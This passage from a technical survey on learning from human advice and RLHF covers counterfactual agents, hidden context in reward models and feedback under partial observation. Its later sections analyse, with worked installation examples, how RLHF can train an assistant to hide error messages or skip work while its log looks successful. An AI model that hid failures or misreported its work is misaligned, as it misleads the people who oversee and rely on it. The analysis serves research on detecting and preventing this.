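Actions also affect later states, so the agent has to plan ahead. In a confounded MDP this takes only a small change to the standard method. The agent treats the pair (s, x′) as the state. The physician example then has four states instead of two, one for each combination of hormone level and intended treatment. The value of doing x in the state (s, x′) is

Q(s, x′, x) = E[Yₓ | s, x′] + γ · (the expected value of the best Q available at the next step)

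where the expectation is over the next state and the person's next intention, both of which may depend on x. Ordinary algorithms for Markov decision processes can solve this equation. In the physician example, the solution is always to do the opposite of what the physician intends.

Zhang and Bareinboim (2017), in *Human-Assisted Agent for Sequential Decision-Making*, warn that adding one more observation x′ to the machine's state s sometimes fails. The pair (s, x′) must contain everything from the past that helps to predict the future. It does in a confounded MDP, because the hidden variable is drawn afresh at every step and does not affect the current state. If the hidden variable also affects the current state, the agent may need a longer memory.

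For example, suppose two things can raise today's hormone reading: a hidden infection, which also influences what the physician intends today, and something hidden at the previous visit. If the physician's intention at that visit pointed to the older cause, an infection today is less likely. The agent should therefore take that earlier intention into account, but today's pair (s, x′) does not contain it. An agent that ignored the physician could still treat this environment as an ordinary MDP, so using the physician's advice here makes planning harder, although it also increases reward.

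The general solution is to keep a belief, meaning a probability for each combination of observed and hidden state. At every step the agent estimates how its last action changed the hidden state, then uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to the combinations that make the new observation and intention likely. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of a lasting condition that only the physician can detect. The physician intends to give the drug at 80% of visits if the patient has the condition and at 30% if not. After one visit at which the physician intends to give the drug, the probability of the condition rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.15), or about 0.73. After a second such visit it is about 0.88.

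Unlike adding the intention to the state, this method requires knowing how the physician's decisions depend on the hidden condition, which is hard to estimate if nobody has recorded the condition. Planning is also much slower because there are infinitely many possible beliefs, and exact solutions are impractical for most large problems.

### Learning what an intention means

A real agent would have to estimate E[Yₓ | s, x′] from data. This is easy when the action x and the intention x′ are the same, because the records show what happened to people who received the treatment their physician intended. But the records contain no cases in which people received a treatment other than the intended one.

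Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, worked out how to collect the missing data. They studied bandit problems, in which someone repeatedly makes the same choice, such as which slot machine to play, without affecting later states. In their example, a casino has two machines, and gamblers choose between them depending on whether they are drunk and whether a machine is blinking. The casino has set the payouts to exploit this. Gamblers who choose for themselves win 15% of the time on either machine. Government inspectors, who assign people to machines at random, find that each machine pays out 30% of the time, the legal minimum. Gamblers would win 45% of the time if they switched from the machine they were about to play to the other one.

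When there are only two options, the records and an ordinary randomised trial are enough to work out how well each option would turn out for people who intend to choose the other. In the casino, half of gamblers intend to play the first machine, and the records show that they win on it 15% of the time. If the other half would win on it with probability q, the inspectors' trial gives 0.30 = ½ × 0.15 + ½ × q, so q is 0.45. The same calculation gives 0.85 for the physician's patients in state 0. With three or more options, the method no longer works because each equation contains at least two unknowns.

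The general method is counterfactual randomisation. The researcher or the agent interrupts the person just before they act, writes down what they were going to do, picks an action at random, and records the result. Averaging the results separately for each intention gives the missing values. In an ordinary randomised trial, the assigned action replaces the person's choice, and nobody learns what the person would have chosen. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Realizability and Decision-Making*, formalise the difference and ask which other counterfactual quantities an experiment could measure directly. They assume that a patient can go through a given causal process only once, so an experiment can record what one patient's physician intended and how that patient responded to a different treatment, but not also how the same patient would have responded to the intended treatment.

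In simulations of the casino, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl compared three versions of Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that tries each option about as often as it seems likely to be the best. They measured regret, the total reward lost relative to always making the best choice. Over 1,000 plays, the version that ignored intentions had a regret of about 150, as expected from winning 30% of the time instead of 45%. A version that used the intention as an extra input had a regret of 11. A third version also used the records to estimate the payoff from following an intention, so it only had to learn what happens when people go against their intentions. Its regret was 0.9.

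In their introduction to causal reinforcement learning, Bareinboim and colleagues adapt another standard algorithm to use intentions. They prove that its regret after T plays with K options is at most a constant times K√(T log T), so its average loss per play shrinks towards zero, whereas an algorithm that ignores intentions can lose a fixed average amount per play forever. Bareinboim and colleagues also prove similar results for confounded MDPs.

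They also explain why an intention differs from background information such as a patient's age, which is the same whoever makes the decision. An intention exists only if somebody has made up their mind, so a hospital that stops asking its physicians to decide will have no intentions to record. People also change their minds while they deliberate, so the machine must wait for the final choice, because first thoughts may depend on the hidden facts in a different way.

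### The simulations

Zhang and Bareinboim tested the agents in the physician example, first when they knew all the probabilities (planning) and then when they had to learn by trial and error (online).

| Policy | Cumulative reward, planning | Average reward per episode, online |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 4,649 | 19.2 |
| Random treatment | 12,147 | 49.2 |
| Autonomous agent | 12,162 | 50.2 |
| Counterfactual agent | 19,650 | 79.3 |

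A patient who was healthy at every visit would score about 100 per episode. The autonomous agent barely beat random treatment, even when it knew all the probabilities. Giving it a memory of past visits raised its total only to 12,164, since past visits contain no information about today's mood or wealth. The counterfactual agent did far better with advice from a physician who performed much worse than chance.

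The online counterfactual agent took about 25 episodes to settle on a good policy, while a version that began with 5,000 samples from the physician's records took two. The records are misleading about the effects of treatments in general, but they correctly show what happens when patients receive the treatment the physician chose, so they are useful to a program that interprets them that way.

These results follow almost directly from the reward table. The averages of 19, 50 and 79 lie between the table's values for the two states, or very near them. The simulations confirm that the algorithms find the right policies and show how fast they learn, but they are not evidence about real physicians. The example also makes advice look unusually valuable, because every intention identifies the best treatment and the rule for using it is simple. The casino example has the same structure. So does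 the shop-restocking example in the later introduction by Bareinboim and colleagues, where the best policy is again to do the opposite of what the manager intends. With a competent expert, the agent would follow the advice most of the time and improve less on the expert's results. In the example of harm avoided, a counterfactual agent would do exactly what people intended and avoid the same 1.2 points of harm as they do, which is still better than replacing them.

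### Whether people would keep giving honest advice

The theory requires the person to keep forming and reporting sincere intentions while the machine overrules them, as it always does in the physician example. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, argue that people who cannot enforce their choice have little reason to state it or even think about it, and that their answers may become less reliable after the machine repeatedly contradicts them. They also note that trials of treatment sequences do not normally record what the physician or patient would have chosen. For example, one trial assigned 630 people with chronic back pain to treatments in two stages without recording the physicians' recommendations.

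The advice would quickly lose value if the physician gave it carelessly. If their stated intention matched their real one only 60% of the time, doing the opposite of the stated intention in state 0 would give a 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.61 chance of health, not much better than the 0.55 available without any advice.

A change in how the person decides could do more harm. If the physician read some new research and began to choose the better treatment every time, an agent that went on doing the opposite would reduce its patients' chances from 0.85 to 0.25. A physician who noticed that the agent always did the opposite could also reverse their reports, asking for the treatment they did not want in order to get the one they preferred, which in this example is the worse one. Both changes are plausible, since the physician would see the results of being overruled. An agent that continued to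 measure health could detect the decline and relearn how to interpret the physician's intentions, but some patients would receive the wrong treatment in the meantime. The proofs rule out such changes by assuming that the person's decision rule stays the same.

Laurendeau and colleagues propose a way to avoid asking people for advice after overruling them. In an initiation regime, the person stays in charge until the algorithm calculates that it would be better to take over. The algorithm can use every intention up to and including the first one it overrules, and afterwards it relies on those intentions and measured data. The time of takeover can differ between patients. Leaving the person in charge throughout and using the algorithm from the start are both initiation regimes, so the best initiation regime is at least as good as either.

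The drawback is that the algorithm loses all later advice. In the physician example, it could overrule the physician once, with a 0.85 chance of health at that visit, but the chance would then drop to about 0.55 in state 0, eliminating most of the counterfactual agent's advantage. The loss would be smaller if the hidden fact lasted, as a diagnosis does, because early intentions would remain informative.

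Another option is to let the person decide last. In McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity*, the algorithm only recommends a treatment, and a person with private information chooses it. The person then has good reason to think about the decision. But the result depends on how the person responds to recommendations, and the physician in the example would have to accept that their own judgement was wrong every time.

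### Advice about actions and feedback about rewards

The counterfactual agent can learn from a physician who is always wrong because it measures the patients' health separately. The physician's intention is a clue to the hidden facts, like an instrument reading. If the physician is consistently wrong, the agent can discover this by comparing the intentions with the outcomes, and then correct for it. This requires the agent to observe the true reward, and Zhang and Bareinboim assume that the person and the machine share the same reward function.

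In RLHF and methods such as TAMER, the person's judgements replace that measurement. Suppose the hospital could not measure health and instead trained its program on the physician's approval, which the physician gave whenever they would have chosen the same treatment. In state 0, each treatment would win approval for half of the patients, so a program without access to mood or wealth would have no reason to prefer either one. If the program were also given the physician's intended action, it would learn that following the intention always earns approval, and its patients' chance of health would fall from 0.55 to 0.25.

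The guarantee still holds for approval in this case, since the program with access to intentions receives more of it. The guarantee does not cover health, and the program could not learn from any amount of further approval data that the physician had been wrong.

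## Theory of comparisons that depend on facts missing from the data

A program trained on one physician's approval learns that physician's mistakes. Most reward models learn from many people, who may disagree for reasons the data do not record, such as differences in expertise, purpose, or knowledge of the case. The reward model receives only the prompt and the responses but has to turn everyone's choices into a single score for each response.

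*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the missing facts hidden context, meaning anything that affects a preference judgement but the reward model does not receive. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This makes the answers slightly better for most customers and much worse for those who need the grant to afford college.

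### How a reward model combines conflicting choices

Suppose a reward model has to score two answers, A and B, to the same question. In 60% of cases, A is better by 1 point. In the other 40%, the user has a deadline that only B mentions, and B is better by 10 points. Users know which case they are in and always choose the better answer, but the data doesn't record which case it was. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. But B is better on average, by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4 points. Collecting more comparisons would not correct the ranking, because A would still win about 60% of them.

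Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general theorem about this. Let p(a, b) be the probability that a person prefers response a to response b, averaged over the hidden context. The Borda count of a is its average probability of winning against the n available responses:

BC(a) = (1/n) · [p(a, b₁) + p(a, b₂) + … + p(a, bₙ)]

The list includes a itself, and comparing a with itself counts as a tie, scored ½. The theorem is that standard preference learning ranks responses by their Borda counts. In the example, A's count is 0.55 and B's is 0.45.

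The proof uses the condition that, at the model's best fit, each response's predicted wins add up to the same total as its actual wins. If the totals differed, raising or lowering the response's score would improve the fit. All responses face the same list of opponents, so a response with a higher score has a higher predicted total. A response with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the best-fit condition to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who found it before Bradley and Terry did.

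The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each response any score. Real reward models calculate scores from shared parameters, which can cause further errors. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model limited to a weighted sum of fixed features can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every judge agrees on the right order.

Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the Borda count as a voting rule in the 18th century. When choices are noiseless, a response's Borda count is its average percentile rank across the hidden contexts, so it ignores how much better one response is than the next. This protects the majority from a few people with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge can be an advantage, but in the Pell Grant example it hurts the people with the most at stake.

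### Rankings that depend on the other options

The average can lose even when most people agree with it. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three responses:

| Response | Value in 60% of cases | In 30% | In 10% | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

A has the highest average and beats each of the others 60% of the time, but the reward model ranks B first because B beats C 90% of the time. If the developers had left C out, A would have come first. This is a problem for language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that adding near-copies of one response can change the scores of the others, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

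Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the rule also gives judges an incentive to misreport their preferences. If the three columns represent three groups of people, the 60% who like A best could claim to prefer C to B. B's count would then fall to 0.40, and A would win.

Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the reward model. Halpern and colleagues show that this replaces the Borda count with Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many majority votes they win. Here it would rank A first. *Differential Voting* (2026) describes training losses that imitate Copeland's rule and other voting rules, so that developers can choose one deliberately. But no rule based on majority votes would rank B first in the two-answer example, because B loses the only majority vote.

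### When the ranking matches the average

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the two rankings agree when the hidden context adds a random amount to each response's value, drawn independently from the same distribution, and small differences between these amounts are possible. Ordinary lapses of judgement may come close to meeting these conditions. A user's deadline does not meet them, because it raises the value of one particular answer.

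Without such conditions, even unlimited noiseless comparisons are not enough to determine which response has the higher average value. Suppose A is always worth 0. In one population, B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, for an average of 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, for an average of −1. Both populations choose B half the time, so any method that uses only the comparisons must give the same answer for both, and that answer will be wrong for one of them.

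Random mistakes that follow the logistic choice model help, as they do with a single judge. In the two-answer example, the 60% who gain 1 point from A would choose it 73% of the time, and the others would almost never choose it. A would win only 44% of comparisons, so the model would correctly rank B first. But choice probabilities cannot exceed 100%, so they differ little between a large gain and a very large one. If those 60% gained 3 points instead of 1, A would win 57% of comparisons and rank first, although B would still be 2.2 points better on average.

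Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much value can be lost this way. They assume that values lie between 0 and 1 and a number β sets how reliably people choose the better response. With β = 5, a person choosing between responses worth 1 and 0 picks the better one 99% of the time. If each person makes only one comparison, their bound implies that for every method there is some population on which it achieves at most about 40% of the best possible average value. The worst case for standard RLHF is at least about twice as bad as this limit when β is large, and it can be far worse when a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. These theorems concern the least favourable populations, and typical losses could be much smaller.

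Asking each person more than one question can recover some of the missing information. With only one comparison per person, it is impossible to distinguish a population that is indifferent from one split between two strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report proofs that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of views, if people's values follow a fairly simple structure.

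### Learning a distribution of values

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is distributional preference learning. Instead of a single score, the model outputs a distribution of values for each response, to represent how its value varies with the hidden context. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. It predicts that a beats b with probability

Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

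where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Training is otherwise the same as for an ordinary reward model. Another version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced values. In both, a wide distribution suggests that people judged the response by different standards.

The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which people compared chatbot responses. Half of the comparisons concern which response is more helpful, and half concern which is less harmful. A model trained on all of them does not receive the purpose of each comparison. In the original data, however, the prompts gave clues to the purpose, because most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data for the opposite purpose, which made the hidden context stronger.

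In the version with means and standard deviations, the text explained a share of the variation in value equal to 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. The ten-value version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The drop for the combined data shows that the method detected the mixture without labels made for that purpose. But the two versions gave such different results for the same data that the share is better suited to comparing datasets than to measuring how much context is missing from one.

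The wide distributions also had a practical use. The researchers collected jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response, and checked how often each reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one. The standard model trained on the combined data did so for 25% of the prompts. The ten-value model did so for 32% when the researchers scored each response by the average of its distribution, but for only 13% when they used the 1st percentile. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. The researchers did not train a chatbot on these reward models.

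Developers can infer from a wide distribution that something is missing, but not what it is or whose judgement should count. Scoring by a low percentile is one way to settle the disagreement, and it worked here because the disputed responses were harmful. In the Pell Grant example, it would penalize the disputed information about grants and make the chatbot even less likely to mention it. The method also can't recover the averages from choices that don't contain them. In the two-answer example, the model with means and standard deviations would still give A the higher mean, because A wins more than half the time.

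Some disagreement may not reflect preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer without having an opinion, or make one up on the spot. In their analysis of two datasets, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points out of 100. Random errors alone would mostly cancel out, so the inconsistent raters must have leaned in a particular direction. Some of them may still have had real opinions that differed from everyone else's.

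### When the hidden purpose also shapes the prompt

So far the hidden context has affected only which response a person chooses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that it can also affect which responses the person judges, because many users write the prompts themselves. Their example is medical experts, who ask about niche topics and also like technical answers.

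Suppose half of the users are experts. Experts prefer a technical answer to a plain one 90% of the time, and non-experts do so 20% of the time. If the developers assigned prompts at random, the technical answer would win 55% of comparisons on every topic. That would be a correct average, though it would suit neither group well. Now suppose users write their own prompts and experts write 90% of the niche questions. The technical answer then wins 83% of comparisons on niche topics, and the reward model will learn this as an effect of the topic. A non-expert who asks a niche question will probably get a technical answer, although non-experts prefer one only 20% of the time.

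In the second case, expertise is an unobserved confounder, as age was in the clinic with two drugs. The reward model can predict choices accurately as long as the same people keep asking the same questions. Its predictions fail when that pattern changes, for example when the public becomes interested in a niche topic.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the prompt and the two responses as a treatment, and the person's choice as its outcome. They prove that the recorded choice rates show how people would choose if the developers set the texts, provided that three assumptions hold:

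- **Consistency:** the recorded choice is the one that the person would make when assigned those texts.
- **Unconfoundedness:** nothing hidden affects both which texts a person sees and what they choose.
- **Positivity:** every combination of a prompt and two responses has some chance of appearing.

Positivity can't realistically hold for whole texts, because almost every prompt is new. The researchers replace it with two weaker assumptions: a limited set of features, such as topic and accuracy, determines how people value a response, and every combination of those features can appear. If a known purpose is a confounder, the assumptions about which texts people see must hold separately for each purpose. Together these assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, and the proof doesn't show that any real dataset meets them.

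Reward models can be less accurate on combinations of qualities that are rare in the training data, even if those combinations are possible. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained reward models on responses that varied in truthfulness and instruction-following, then tested them on pairs in which one response was better on one quality and worse on the other. Accuracy was 64.5% when the two qualities were uncorrelated in training and 57.8% when their correlation was 0.9. The correlation in the full dataset they used is 0.63.

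### A case study with two purposes

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied confounding directly using the relabelled version of HH-RLHF. They varied the share of training examples in which the judge's purpose matched the type of prompt, from 50%, where the prompt gives no clue to the purpose, to 100%, as in the original data. Each training set had 30,000 examples, split equally between the two purposes. They trained three kinds of model on text representations from the language model Llama 3 8B, with five random seeds for each setting.

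The base model took the judge's purpose as an extra input. The two-headed model converted the text into a shared set of features and then scored them separately for each purpose. The adversarial model added a second network trained to predict the purpose from those features, and training penalized features that made the purpose easy to predict. The penalty was meant to remove information about the type of prompt while keeping whatever affects people's preferences.

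The important test used mismatched examples, such as judging the helpfulness of responses to a prompt written to provoke harm. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Matching examples in training | Base model | Two-headed model | Adversarial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

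As the share of matching training examples increased from 50% to 100%, the adversarial model's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 68.4% on matching examples but fell by ten points on mismatched ones. A developer who tested only on data like the training data would have seen the small improvement and missed the drop. The better designs helped when the training data included at least some mismatched examples, but when it included none, the adversarial model did worst of the three.

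Part of the drop may have occurred because GPT-3.5 labeled the mismatched examples. Models trained only on matching examples had never seen its labels, and it agreed with the human labels only 63% of the time when judging for the same purpose. All three models also received the judge's purpose, which made the experiment easier than most real cases in that respect. When the purpose is unknown, the researchers suggest asking users to explain their choices or using information about the users. They also recommend assigning prompts at random, which would remove this kind of confounding but not the differences between judges.

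### Raters whose state changes

Hidden context can also vary within one person. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that stressful working conditions lead raters to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation.

If strain affects a fraction f of the labels and changes the probability of a choice by δ in those labels, it changes the overall probability by f × δ. Suppose strain affects 20% of labels and raises the probability of choosing the more comforting response from 50% to 65%. The overall probability rises to 53%, and the reward model scores that response 0.12 points higher than the other. Training the policy can amplify this small difference. With a weak penalty of τ = 0.1 for departing from the reference policy, the best policy's odds of giving the comforting response over the other would be 3.3 times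 the reference policy's odds.

Hiring more raters would not remove the shift if strain pushes them all in the same direction. Shared working conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels are only about as informative as those of 48 independent raters.

All of these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that strain changes the choices of RLHF raters, and most of the evidence of strain comes from related jobs such as content moderation. They propose an audit that compares models' responses to 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others neutral, and plan to pilot it on three versions of an openly available model. A positive result would show that the audit can detect differences in emotional style, but not that raters' strain caused them.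 Testing that would require the raters' own records or a controlled experiment.

### Telling a biased user from an unbiased one

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that it can be impossible to detect a person's bias from their behaviour and correct for it. They model a user who repeatedly chooses between options, learns from the results, and sometimes misperceives them. Suppose two options succeed 40% and 60% of the time, but the user mistakes half of all failures for successes, so the options appear to succeed 70% and 80% of the time. An unbiased user whose options really succeeded that often would behave identically, so a program given only the choices cannot tell the two users apart. In simulations of such pairs, classifiers were right 50% of the time. A program that was also given the true results learned to distinguish them, much as the counterfactual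 agent could discover that the physician was wrong by measuring patients' health.

Biechy and colleagues prove a more hopeful theorem for confirmation bias, in which users discount an option's failures more the more they believe in it. If the program makes a favoured option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user gives up on it, while a sufficiently biased user sticks with it. In simulations, 16 forced failures in a row reliably distinguished the two types, and a version that let users choose freely took 27 rounds. The theorem assumes that the user learns in one of two known ways and starts out confident enough in the option. The same test can fail when the misperception does not depend on the user's beliefs, and it is unknown whether choices alone could reveal confirmation bias.

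The researchers warn that even 16 forced failures would frustrate real users or drive them away. They say developers should never fabricate results, and that tests on people should use real counter-evidence in low-stakes tasks that participants have consented to.

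## Theory of feedback from a person who sees less than the machine

Unlike the judges in the Pell Grant example, who knew something that the reward model did not receive, the judges of the robot hand saw too little. Lang and colleagues worked out what ordinary RLHF learns in this situation. They assume that the agent observes the whole state, while a single judge with fixed values sees only part of each trajectory. They otherwise keep the ideal conditions under which comparisons reveal the optimal policies, so any failure must come from the judge's limited view.

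### From the judge's view to the learned reward

The main example is the AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. It first installs the drivers for a graphics card, which is worth 1 point to the user. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, which lets programs run calculations on the card. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. Suppose hiding a failure subtracts 1 more point, because the user dislikes it.

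The user judges the assistant by its log. In general, an observation function O turns each state into what the judge sees, so a trajectory s produces a sequence of observations O(s). The judge's belief B(s′ | o) is the probability they give to trajectory s′ after seeing observations o. If the log shows that the drivers were installed and contains nothing about CUDA, the assistant either stopped after the drivers or hid a failed CUDA installation. A judge who finds these equally likely expects a return of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

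This expected return is the observation return function:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′)

The sum runs over every trajectory s′ that the judge considers possible. For the four main outcomes, it gives:

| What happened | What the log contains | True return G | Expected return G_obs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped after the drivers | Drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Hidden failure | Drivers | −5 | −2 |
| Visible failure | Drivers, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
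| Success | Drivers, CUDA | 11 | 11 |

The judge chooses between trajectories as in the Bradley–Terry model, but with these expected returns in place of the true ones. A hidden failure looks 2 points better than a visible one, so the judge prefers it 88% of the time. A standard learner treats the choices as if the judge had seen everything, so it converts the 88% back into a difference of 2 points and scores the hidden failure higher, although the hidden failure is 1 point worse. With unlimited comparisons, the learner recovers G_obs for every trajectory, up to an additive constant. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about standard RLHF.

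Reinforcement learning then searches for the policy π that maximizes J_obs(π), the average of G_obs over the trajectories π produces. J_obs(π) measures how good the policy's behaviour looks to the judge, while the policy's true value is J(π), the average of G over the same trajectories. The derivation requires that a given state always looks the same to the judge. If chance affects what the judge sees, their choice probabilities no longer translate exactly into G_obs.

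The judge in this example knows that the log is incomplete and allows for a hidden failure. The error comes from the learner, which treats a judgement about the log as a judgement about what happened.

### Overestimating and underestimating the agent

For each trajectory, Lang and colleagues define an overestimation error and an underestimation error:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

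In the table, the judge overestimates the hidden failure by 3 points and underestimates stopping by 3 points. Averaging each kind of error over the trajectories a policy produces gives the policy's overestimation error, Ē⁺(π), and its underestimation error, Ē⁻(π). If each answer is either right (1) or wrong (0) and the judge is always certain, Ē⁺ is the share of all answers that are wrong but that the judge accepts.

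Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if it looks better (higher J_obs) and the judge overestimates it more (higher Ē⁺). It shows overjustification if it does worse (lower J) but the judge underestimates it less (lower Ē⁻). The paper's example of overjustification is a PhD student who meets with an advisor for an hour a week. The student could report last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan. Spending the full hour on the report would give the advisor a more accurate picture of the work but leave no time for planning.

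Deceptive inflation does not require intent. Lang and colleagues borrow a philosophical definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. A policy can do this without representing the judge's beliefs, because training rewarded behaviour that made those beliefs false. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues use a narrower definition that does require intent. Under that definition, deceptive inflation alone would not show that a system had deceived anyone, although the user with the failed installation would be just as misinformed.

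### Why one of the two failures must occur

The paper's Theorem 4.5 compares a truly optimal policy π* with a policy π_obs that maximizes J_obs. It assumes that a given state always looks the same to the judge, that π_obs is not truly optimal, and that π* does not maximize J_obs. Under these conditions, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*.

The proof is short. At most one of the two errors is above zero for any trajectory, so E⁺(s) − E⁻(s) always equals G_obs(s) − G(s). Averaging over a policy's trajectories gives

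Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

Of the two policies, only π_obs looks best and only π* is truly best, so replacing π* with π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J. The difference J_obs − J therefore rises. Because this difference equals Ē⁺ − Ē⁻, Ē⁺ must rise, Ē⁻ must fall, or both. A rise in Ē⁺ together with a higher J_obs is called deceptive inflation. A fall in Ē⁻ together with a lower J is called overjustification.

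*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality. For a worse policy to look best, the gap between how good it looks and how good it is must exceed the best policy's gap by at least the difference in their true returns. For example, a policy that is 5 points worse than the best one can look best only if the judge's average error favours it by at least 5 points more than it favours the best one.

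The theorem applies to trusting and suspicious judges alike, because the proof assumes nothing about how the judge forms beliefs. But it sets no minimum on the harm, which could be tiny. It also doesn't apply when the best policy also looks best to the judge, and it doesn't establish how often this happens.

### When hiding an error looks best

In the installation example, we can calculate exactly when the assistant will hide errors. Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds half the time. The assistant can stop after installing the drivers, attempt the CUDA installation with errors logged, or attempt it with errors hidden. Let p_H be the probability the judge assigns to a hidden failure when the log contains nothing about CUDA.

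| Policy after installing the drivers | True value J | J_obs if p_H = 0.5 | J_obs if p_H = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Install and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

Logging errors is actually the best policy. If the judge's suspicion is 0.5, hiding errors looks one point better to the judge than logging them, so RLHF selects hiding. The judge overestimates this policy by 1.5 points on average, which makes it a case of deceptive inflation. If the suspicion is 0.9, logging errors looks best, and RLHF selects it.

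The threshold comes from comparing the two ways to fail. A visible failure gives a total return of −4. If r is the extra cost of hiding a failure, a log with nothing about CUDA has an expected return of 1 − p_H(5 + r). Hiding looks better when this is above −4, which means

p_H < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 1, the judge's suspicion must exceed about 0.83 to prevent hiding. With r = 5, meaning the judge dislikes hidden failures more, a suspicion above 0.5 is enough. With r = 0, hiding looks better to any judge who is not certain of a hidden failure, though it then does no harm by the judge's standards. The chance that the installation succeeds does not affect the threshold, because both policies succeed equally often and every success appears in the log.

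The chance of success does affect whether the assistant should try. If it is 10%, stopping has the highest true value, 1, compared with −2.5 for logging errors and −3.4 for hiding them. But a judge with a suspicion of 0.9 expects a value of −4.4 from an assistant that stops. RLHF then leads to overjustification by selecting the installation with errors logged, which usually fails but shows that the assistant is not hiding anything.

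Making the judge less suspicious would not solve this. If the judge's suspicion were 0.5, the assistant would attempt the installation and hide the errors. No level of suspicion makes stopping look best to the judge. An assistant that tries the installation and hides any failure produces either the same log as stopping or a log that shows a success, so it always looks at least as good.

### When too much suspicion causes waste

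In the other main example, the log omits successes instead of failures. The assistant installs Python, a programming language, and can then install NumPy, an add-on for numerical calculations. The log shows only errors by default, so it doesn't record a successful NumPy installation. The assistant can also produce a long, detailed log that proves the installation worked, but the user would rather not see this log.

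Relative to stopping after Python, a successful installation is worth 5 points and a failed one costs 1. The long log reduces the value of a success by r points. Let p_D be the judge's trust, meaning the probability they give to a quiet success when the log contains nothing about NumPy. With a 50% chance of success and r = 1, the values are:

| Policy after installing Python | True value | Apparent value if p_D = 0.9 | Apparent value if p_D = 0.1 |
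|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Install with the default log | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A trusting judge assumes that the silent log means success, so the assistant can get the credit without installing NumPy. A suspicious judge doesn't believe in quiet successes, so the assistant pays the cost of the long log to prove that it did the work. The switch between the two comes at

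p_D = (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5

where p is the chance of success. In this case it comes at 0.3.

The default log is best, but no level of trust makes it look best, because stopping always leaves a silent log, while installing with the default log sometimes leaves an error. The result does not depend on the judge comparing expected returns. Lang and colleagues give a similar example in which the best action and a worse one look the same, except that the best action occasionally leads to a visibly different outcome. However the judge chooses between the two appearances, standard RLHF cannot learn to prefer the best action, because it scores only what the judge sees.

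When the trusting judge's assistant stops after Python, its behaviour meets the paper's definitions of both deceptive inflation and overjustification. It counts as overjustification because the judge slightly underestimated the policy that really installs NumPy and no longer underestimates anything. But the term describes the behaviour poorly, because the assistant has not wasted any effort on informing the judge.

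### How well the simulations matched

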